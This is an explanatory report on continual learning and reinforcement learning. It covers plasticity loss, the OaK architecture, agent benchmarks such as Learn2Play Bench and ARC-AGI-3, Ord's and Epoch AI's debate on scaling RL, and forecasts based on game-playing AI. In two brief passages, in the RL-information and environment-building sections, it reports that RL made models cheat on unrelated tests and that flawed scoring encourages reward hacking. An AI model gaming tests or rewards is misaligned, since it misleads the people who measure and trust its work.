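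All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first round, but the one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh, when it had been trained on 280 billion tokens. The largest first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because it could apply what it had learned from the other languages.

Larger models therefore go longer before the problem becomes noticeable, but a model ten times as large goes less than ten times as long. The delay could still be long for very large models, but the experiment can't settle this because it tested models far smaller than today's leading ones.

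Plasticity loss also depends on how suddenly the data changes. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) point out that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, whereas real change is often gradual. The word "sick", for example, came to mean "cool" while its older meaning stayed in use. When Liu and Mou made changes gradual in several ways, such as replacing old examples with new ones a few at a time, plasticity loss became much less severe. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a little, so training can follow them. A sudden change can leave the network stuck with a poor solution.

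But abrupt change can't be the only cause of plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it when they mixed all the languages from the start, and Dohare and colleagues' robot failed on a floor that never changed. Gradual change probably makes the problem milder without removing it.

### A world too big to learn once

Under Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, an agent can only approximate the world, so it has reason to keep learning even if the world stays the same. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023) summarises Javed's version as the claim that, for many problems, the agent can't represent the best policy or value function.

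To see why this favours continual learning, imagine a heating controller that can store only one number as its forecast of the outdoor temperature. The temperature is 0°C for half the year and 20°C for the other half. The best fixed forecast is 10°C, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. A controller that moves its forecast halfway to the actual temperature each day is wrong by 20 degrees on the first day of a new season, then by 10, 5 and so on. Its average error over the year is about 0.2 degrees.

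A controller with room for two numbers and a calendar could get every day right without further learning. So whether an agent needs to keep learning depends on how much it can store compared with what its job requires. Language models can store a great deal and look up more. Sutton and Javed reply that the world will always be too big for an agent to model fully, because it contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other, however large they are.

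This is also why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates data leaves out things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

Their interviewer, Sonya Huang of Sequoia, objected that many newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, then adjust their systems for real roads, and that this has worked well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from reality and fix them. He wants the agent to do this itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the road.

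Javed concedes that a simulator can be good enough for a difficult real-world task, but argues that few tasks are valuable enough to justify the cost of a large team of engineers. That argument would weaken if AI agents could do the engineers' work. An agent that compared a simulator with real measurements and rewrote the simulator's code would be doing much of what Javed asks for, even if the agent's own weights never changed.

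### The OaK architecture step by step

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that learns in this way. In *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the agent learns continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating its own abstractions. Without abstractions, planning a trip to another city would mean thinking through every muscle movement.

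The agent creates them in five steps. The table illustrates these steps with a delivery robot in an office building and lists the gaps that Sutton and Javed describe in the interview.

| Step | What the robot does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construct a feature | Notices that "the lift door is open" is a useful thing to keep track of | A general way to find the right abstractions |
| Pose a subtask | Sets itself the goal of getting the lift door open | No separate gap named |
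| Learn an option | Learns to press the button and wait, and to stop once the door opens | Continual learning in deep networks |
| Learn a model of the option | Learns that this takes about 40 seconds and leaves it in front of an open lift | Continual learning in deep networks |
| Plan with the model | Compares the lift with the ramp without imagining every turn of its wheels | Planning with models and abstractions that the agent has learned for itself |

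An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. Once the robot has an option for opening the lift door, it can build on that option, for example by treating "on the third floor" as another feature. Repeating the five steps should therefore produce higher and higher levels of abstraction.

Sutton regards continual deep learning as almost the most important gap, because solving it would make the others easier. He also says that nobody has yet built an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. MuZero seems to be a counterexample, since it learned a model of each game and searched with it. Javed qualifies the claim by saying that nobody has done this with abstractions the agent discovered itself, which is more defensible. MuZero did learn its own internal description of the board, but it planned one move at a time and had nothing like an option.

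Sutton says the group has "a vision and inklings" of how to do all the steps, so OaK is best understood as a research plan.

### How well agents learn unfamiliar games

Existing agents, which learn through notes and context, already do well on short tests. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, tested agents on 20 new text games with hidden and often strange rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but working hard doesn't. Because the rules are new, an agent can't rely on what it read in training. It plays each game five times, or ten if it's especially hard, and its weights don't change.

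Between 21 and 30 students also played each game. In the table, 100 is a reference score, usually the best possible. The gain measures the change from an agent's early attempts to its late ones. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, which are software that gives a model its tools and manages its context.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
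| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average human | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The best humans had the highest peak score, but the comparison favours them because Li and colleagues took the best of at least 21 people for each game and averaged three runs for each agent. The leading agents scored far above the average student, although only the agents were allowed to write code.

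Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more than agents do. From one attempt to the next, the top three humans repeated less of their previous sequence of actions than agents did. After their score dropped, these humans set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for agents based on Opus 5. With so few human cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also picked these people for their high scores, and the agents in this comparison used weaker setups than Claude Code, including one with no memory between attempts.

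Individual games show more clearly how learning through notes can fail. In a game about making gems, one agent combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. The instructions it wrote for later attempts then ruled out a range of combinations it had never tried, and it got stuck at 83 points out of a possible 791. Agents also vary in how well they apply a rule to new circumstances. When the characters and objects changed between attempts but the rules didn't, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, while Opus 5's improvement slowed only a little.

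AI agents have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual environments that an agent must figure out by acting in them. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which the ARC Prize Foundation published at the launch, reported that people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

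These scores strongly suggest that an agent can master something unfamiliar with frozen weights. They also depend on the setup. The adapted setup added about 30 points to Astra's score, and in Learn2Play Bench, moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code added 7 points to its best attempts.

But neither test lasts long enough to show whether an agent could keep learning for months. In Learn2Play Bench, an agent has at most ten attempts at a game and starts the next game with no memory of the last, so it never has to keep an old skill while learning many new ones. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose over eight months because developers released new models and setups, not because any single agent kept learning throughout that time.

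### Storing lessons from past tasks

Office work is more varied than repeated attempts at one game, so an agent has to decide which of its past lessons apply. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated phone with 12 apps. An agent based on GPT-5 mini worked through 244 tasks and wrote down a lesson after each. One lesson was to look up people's addresses in the contacts app before emailing them. The agent then attempted 76 new tasks with the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments. For each new task, another model picked the 20 most relevant lessons.

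The agent's success rate was 56.1% with the lessons and 48.3% without them. The lessons mostly made the agent more reliable. It succeeded more often in all three of its tries at a task, but solved only a few tasks that it had failed every time without the lessons. RL on language models often has a similar effect. In a second test, on customer service, the lessons raised the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and the agent did slightly worse on telecom problems.

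It isn't clear how much an agent should condense its experience. Allard and colleagues found that full records of past tasks made their agent slightly worse than having no memory. But in Learn2Play Bench, the model Kimi K3 did better with full records than with any method that condensed them. Full records may be more useful when the agent is about to play the same game again, and they let it correct a hasty conclusion later.

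Allard and colleagues' agent gathered all its lessons before the test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as lessons accumulate over months. One result suggests that accumulation could be a problem. When the team gave the agent randomly chosen lessons, its success rate peaked at about 40 to 60 lessons and fell when they added more. An agent that wrote one lesson per task could pass that number within days. After that, its success would depend on choosing the right lessons from a growing collection, including some that were outdated or contradicted others.

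## What experience costs and how far it can be scaled

Everything the systems in those experiments learned came from attempts that cost money to run. AlphaGo Zero could play many games a second, but a language model may write thousands of words before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right. The more an attempt costs and the less a system learns from it, the sooner RL becomes too expensive to continue.

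### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a check with probability p, the result provides an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is never more than 1. When success is 1% likely, a pass is so surprising that it provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only 0.014. The average is about 0.08 bits.

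Next-word prediction gives a model something to learn from at every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares this with reinforcement learning (RL) in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. The table combines this estimate with Ord's rough figures for the length of an attempt.

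| Training | Tokens per result | Average information per result | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 1 | About 3 bits | 3 |
| Hard mathematics problem, 50% success | 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| Hard mathematics problem, 1% success | 10,000 | 0.08 bits | 0.000008 |
| Software task that takes a person about 1.5 hours, 50% success | 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 0.000001 |

By this count, pre-training provides 30,000 times as much information per token as RL on the mathematics problem at 50% success, and 3 million times as much as RL on the software task. Longer tasks widen the gap.

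Some bits of information teach a model more than others, however. Ord points out that much of the information in pre-training has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful. The wins and losses in AlphaGo Zero's first run came to at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, and they were enough to train a superhuman player. The program got more out of each game by also learning from its search. GRPO has no such search, so the shortage of information may matter more for language models.

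Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information per attempt. But Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from even a very detailed score.

Ord's best guess is that the shortage limits how many subjects a model can learn more than how well it can learn each one. RL can make a model very good at the subjects its developers chose, but pre-training also covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose. That would fit the game programs, which were superhuman at one game and useless at others. RL on mathematics and code did make models cheat more in unrelated tests, so its effects can spread. But a general habit of gaming scores probably takes much less information to learn than a subject like medicine.

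### A curve for predicting RL

These figures limit what a model could learn from an attempt, but don't predict what it will learn. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training language models with RL, mostly on mathematics problems, and found that the share of new problems a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

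R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for RL, R(C) is the resulting pass rate, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2, with a ceiling of 0.6 and a B of 1. When C equals C_mid, the denominator is 2, so the model gains half of the 0.4 between its start and its ceiling and reaches 0.40. With ten times as much compute, its total gain is 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36, and it reaches 0.56.

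| Computing spent on RL | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C_mid | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A larger B gets the model to its ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. Most of the design choices Khatri and colleagues tested mainly changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling.

They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Such predictions can help a developer decide whether to continue a run. But these curves were extended to only two or three times the hours they were fitted to, and a run near its ceiling is easier to predict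 because its performance changes little when its computing doubles.

The ceilings differed between methods, and sometimes for mundane reasons. The software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (In the full ScaleRL recipe, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, perhaps because other parts of the recipe already kept training stable.)

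Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but they slowed progress at first, so a developer who judged them by a short run would have rejected them. Scout, the larger model, overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing the smaller one used. So a run that levels off may have reached the limit of a particular model, set of problems and method, and changing any of these could raise that limit.

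### Ord's case that RL is running out of cheap gains

Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that developers would soon be unable to afford much more RL. He compared spending more on RL with spending more on inference (running the trained model), for example by letting the model reason for longer.

The argument starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Multiplying o1's inference computing by 100 raised its score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL computing raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In each chart, the score rises by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in computing, but that amount is about half as large for RL. Going from 20% to 80% through RL would therefore take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times as much computing instead of 100 times.

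A later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of both o1 and its successor o3, is roughly consistent with this. The score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. By the same rule, ten times as much RL should raise scores about as much as three times as much inference, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

RL still gave good returns at first because developers had spent so little on it. The table sets pre-training compute to 1.

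| RL computing | Total training computing | Effect on the total of another tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | × 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | × 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | × 9.2 |

Once RL uses as much computing as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount, a factor of 5.5. After that, the total grows almost as fast as RL does. The cost may grow even faster. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their top speed during RL, compared with 15–35% during pre-training, because RL consists largely of generating text. If each unit of computing costs twice as much in RL as in pre-training, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 7.

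In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had already used as much compute on RL as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL compute. For Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean building a million data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity to run them.

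Ord concludes that developers will have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money every time somebody uses the model. He also thinks longer reasoning gives the model more time rather than making it more intelligent.

RL doesn't always have such a poor exchange rate. In the board game Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training improved play about as much as 15 times as much search. The rate was far worse for language models in Ord's figures, which come almost entirely from one company's models.

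### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts part of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, paying for the extra thinking often seems more efficient than paying for more RL. RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, but it does so largely by making long outputs productive, and those outputs are expensive.

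The reply questions the figure of 10,000 more strongly. Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts, and outsiders don't know the details of the training behind those results. Better algorithms can also make RL more efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's RL had improved by as much, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much RL computing, no more than the increase in inference computing needed for the same gain. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget.

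Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk, that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. If so, few outsiders will be able to repeat a study as large as ScaleRL, and the data may stay limited.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the same ability gets cheaper to run each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

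Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models that account for some of this fall, and that the fall could slow. But even a much slower fall would make Ord's inference costs temporary for any fixed task. It would help less with an agent that is supposed to keep taking on harder tasks, because abilities cost the most when they are new. It would also take years to offset Ord's million-fold estimate for RL. If the price of RL fell tenfold every year, it would take six years for a million times as much RL to cost what today's RL does.

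### How much of training is now RL?

Ord's figure of 5.5 applies only when RL uses as much computing as pre-training, and laboratories rarely publish how the two compare. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training computing. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with pre-training.

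The clearest reports of a reversal concern Cursor, which trains its Composer coding models on top of other companies' base models. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that RL for Composer 1.5 used more computing than the pre-training of its base model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the training company DataCamp that about 85% of all the computing went into Cursor's part of the work. That share includes continued pre-training as well as RL. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training followed by large-scale RL, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way.

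Cursor is also a special case, because it wants a model that is good at one kind of work, and it can start from a base model that somebody else paid to train. Its figures show that a developer can find it worthwhile to spend more on RL than on pre-training, but not that the largest laboratories do.

Those laboratories have published better evidence about what RL achieves. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures for their models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't depend on RL, so two models with the same loss but different abilities must differ in what happened after pre-training or in how they were run. The scores below come from an Anthropic index that combines many tests, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic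 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| Models | Pre-training loss | Scores on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

Lorica attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. This fits SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model and got 18 months of progress from later training alone. Some of the gain presumably came from longer reasoning during the tests, which is Ord's point about inference. The loss figures can't separate the effects of RL and longer reasoning, or show how much computing the RL used.

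Recent loss measurements cast doubt on Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress in the models' measured abilities didn't speed up to match, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why. But if pre-training is improving again, developers have options besides longer reasoning.

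Training methods also seem to have become more efficient. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many far fewer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Ord gives about 10²⁵ for the pre-training of o3's generation. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so a less than tenfold increase in computing brought a large improvement. This favours Epoch AI's view that better methods can change the returns, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in RL.

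### Scaling laws in two simulated games

Games allow cleaner measurements than language models because researchers can train hundreds of agents from scratch. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in an October study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They used Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, in which the player gathers resources, fights enemies and explores dungeons. Both games generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't memorise them.

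The team wanted to predict how good an agent would be after 10 or 100 times as much training, but the average score turned out to be a poor guide. Suppose one agent scores 10 on each of three levels, and a slightly better one scores 11, 11 and 60 because it got through a door on the last level and found treasure. The average jumps from 10 to about 27, even though the agent has improved only a little. It might then stay there for a long time while the agent slowly learns to reach the next door.

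Zheng and colleagues therefore used Elo ratings, although the games have only one player. They had every agent play the same 1,024 levels and treated each level as a match, won by whichever agent scored higher. In the example, the better agent wins all three levels, and would still have won the last with a score of 11. Elo ratings depend on how often an agent scores higher, so a few huge rewards can't distort them.

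On this scale, each tenfold increase in computing added a roughly constant number of points, about 241 in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size scores higher on roughly four levels out of five. Laws fitted to smaller runs predicted the ratings of runs with ten times as much computing to within about 45 points. The equivalent law for average score extrapolated less accurately in Starpilot and fit even the existing data poorly in Craftax.

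With 100 times as much computing, the law's predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added about 100 points to the best result, less than half of what the law implies. Zheng and colleagues didn't search for the best settings at that size, which may have lowered the scores, but the trend itself could also be starting to flatten.

Even so, the largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published agent. It played 135 billion frames, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent. In the study, the best use of ten times as much computing was a network about 2.7 times as large that played about 3.7 times as many frames. This suggests that an agent given more computing also needs much more experience, which is hard to supply almost anywhere except in a fast simulator.

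In the Craftax run, a larger network led early in training, fell behind a smaller one, and later regained its lead. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned to fight, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to fight to get in. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from having seen more frames for the same amount of computing. Because this depends on how a particular game hands out rewards, the researchers doubt that a single scaling law could cover every environment.

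Another drawback of the Elo law is that it compares agents only with one another. It could predict that next year's agent will beat this year's on four levels out of five, but not whether either can finish the game.

### Who builds the environments?

Creating a new world for each episode in Craftax takes almost no work or computing. To practise office work, an agent needs files, software, an instruction and some way to score the result, and somebody has to put these together for every task. Preparing problems can take more computing than the RL itself, as it did for AlphaProof.

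Building environments to train and test agents has become a business. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to do this, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Its backers included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers might pay for such a service because building their own environments could be expensive. If each environment takes $2,000 of an expert's time (an assumed figure), 10,000 of them cost $20 million before any model attempts a task.

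The attempts cost money too. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) compares the cost of running several models on the company's own set of office tasks. The company's small model cost $0.13 per task, while Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting cost $8.19. A group of eight attempts, as in the GRPO example, would cost about $1 with the small model and $66 with Fable 5. A laboratory running its own model would pay less, but the difference shows how quickly experience gets more expensive as models get larger and think for longer.

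AI can already help build RL environments. In Cursor's autoinstall system, earlier versions of Composer set up software projects as environments and check that they run. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also generated more complex environments. Running the code reveals many of the mistakes these systems make, as it does for the bug-writing model in Self-play SWE-RL.

Environments are harder to generate automatically when no program can check the work. According to Paper Instruments, research on synthetic tasks has concentrated on verifiable ones, with coding consistently making up the largest share. The company generated tasks such as writing legal chronologies and investment memos, and designed a reward for each. Training on them raised an existing open model's scores on six office-work benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points. This modest gain suggests that AI-generated environments can be useful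 outside coding, though flawed scoring criteria would still encourage reward hacking.

Cursor also trains Composer on how real users respond, as it does Tab, so this training requires no separate environment. Users supply realistic tasks for free, but only the kinds they already bring to a coding assistant, and they have to put up with the model's mistakes while it learns.

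## What forecasters learned from the game-playing record

Forecasters estimating how fast AI might surpass people at other work often start with games, because games have ratings and dated matches going back decades. But this record supports both slow and fast forecasts. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion, while AlphaGo Zero made similar progress at Go in days.

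### Decades by the calendar, days by the training run

The research project AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to improve from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Its estimates are about 49 years for chess (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*), more than 30 years for Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), and about 21 years for StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

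| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Weak point of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | The 1957 rating comes from a graph that gives no source |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Early programs seldom entered tournaments, so they had no ratings |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | The start date is an impression from talking to people who write StarCraft programs |

The end dates also involve some judgement. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as its end date, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, higher than any human's. Counting from Deep Blue's win would shorten the climb to 40 years. The StarCraft figure starts with the original game and ends with its sequel, at a high professional level, because AlphaStar never became superhuman.

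After 36 hours of training, starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. That is how long one finished method took on one set of hardware, whereas the calendar figures cover the time researchers took to find such a method, including the wait for faster computers and the years when hardly anyone was working on the problem.

The number of years research took is therefore a better guide than the length of the training run to when AI will first master a task that no existing method can learn. Once a method works, the length of the training run is the better guide to how much warning people will get. Training is short only where an agent can gather experience quickly, not where each round of learning has to wait for a laboratory experiment.

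### The odds before the match

In 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top player without a head start. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years", and added that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year in *Superintelligence*, reasoning that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years later. People in AI had thought even its win over the much weaker Fan Hui was about ten years off, according to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*.

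Not everyone in the field agreed with the ten-year figure, and Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee match, knew of no rigorous survey behind it. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take at most five years. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass humans in four years, which was one year too early. Following the trend didn't guarantee a good forecast, though, since Bostrom's extrapolation was about eight years too late.

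Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened in December 2015, after DeepMind had beaten Fan Hui at Go but before it announced the result. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast rose from 30% to 90% once people knew about the match. The main surprise therefore came with the announcement in January 2016, not with the win over Lee Sedol in March. But a steady 30% chance each year would make a win more likely than not within two years, so these forecasters didn't think beating a professional was a decade away.

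Beating Lee was a harder test for AlphaGo. According to a later forum comment, the forecast for an AlphaGo win stood at 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus on March 8, the day before the first game. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) gives only the final forecast of 98%, when AlphaGo had already won two games, so it doesn't confirm the 65% figure. Both figures fit the recollection in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* that people thought an AlphaGo win moderately likely.

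Some individuals were much further off. On Good Judgment Open, one superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, then lowered it to 5%. The main argument was that chess programs had needed nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, while AlphaGo had only five months. This used the calendar time a whole field had needed to judge one program that was still training. Another forecaster pointed out that DeepMind had chosen the date and put up a $1 million prize, which it was unlikely to do with only a 5% chance of winning.

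AlphaGo won the match, so a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a forecast of 65% gets 0.12. The crowd then became a little too confident in AlphaGo. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance, and he won one game. By the following January, forecasters in Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) put the chance that any human would at 1%, and none did.

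### The game questions in the 2016 survey

Two months after the match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, eight of them in games (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Levermore (2023) judged which of these milestones AI had met by February 2023, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues gave dates for two of the successes (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

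| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Met in July 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | Mid-2022 | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | Early 2023 | Unmet in February 2023 |
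| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Met in March 2020, or still unmet in 2023 |
| Explain its own moves to a layperson | Mid-2026 | Met by February 2023 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within 10 minutes | Late 2028 | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Early 2034 | Unmet in February 2023 |

AI had met only one of the four milestones due by early 2023, the one for poker. Across all 32 milestones, Levermore found that AI had progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in writing text and code. The researchers' overall Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

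These scores are rough. The survey asked when a leading laboratory could reach a milestone within a year if it chose to, so a milestone that nobody attempted may still have been feasible. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met because DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard test set, but Levermore doesn't. The survey's wording was "all Atari games", and there are hundreds.

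It is also unclear how wrong the Atari forecast was. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probabilities and got a median of early 2025. Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers by another method and got late 2033. If Agent57 counts as reaching the milestone, the forecast was too late by five years or by more than thirteen, depending on the method. A second group, surveyed five or six months before Agent57 appeared, still expected the milestone in 2024.

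Forecasters probably made their largest errors outside games. In 2016, their median forecast for when AI could routinely produce and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals was late 2059. The AI proofs of 2026 don't quite meet that description because people chose most of the problems, but the proofs make that forecast look decades too late.

### What AlphaGo Zero did to an old argument

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky thought one system could improve so fast that it left everyone else behind, a scenario both men called "foom". Hanson expected gradual progress, with many companies contributing specialised parts and knowledge.

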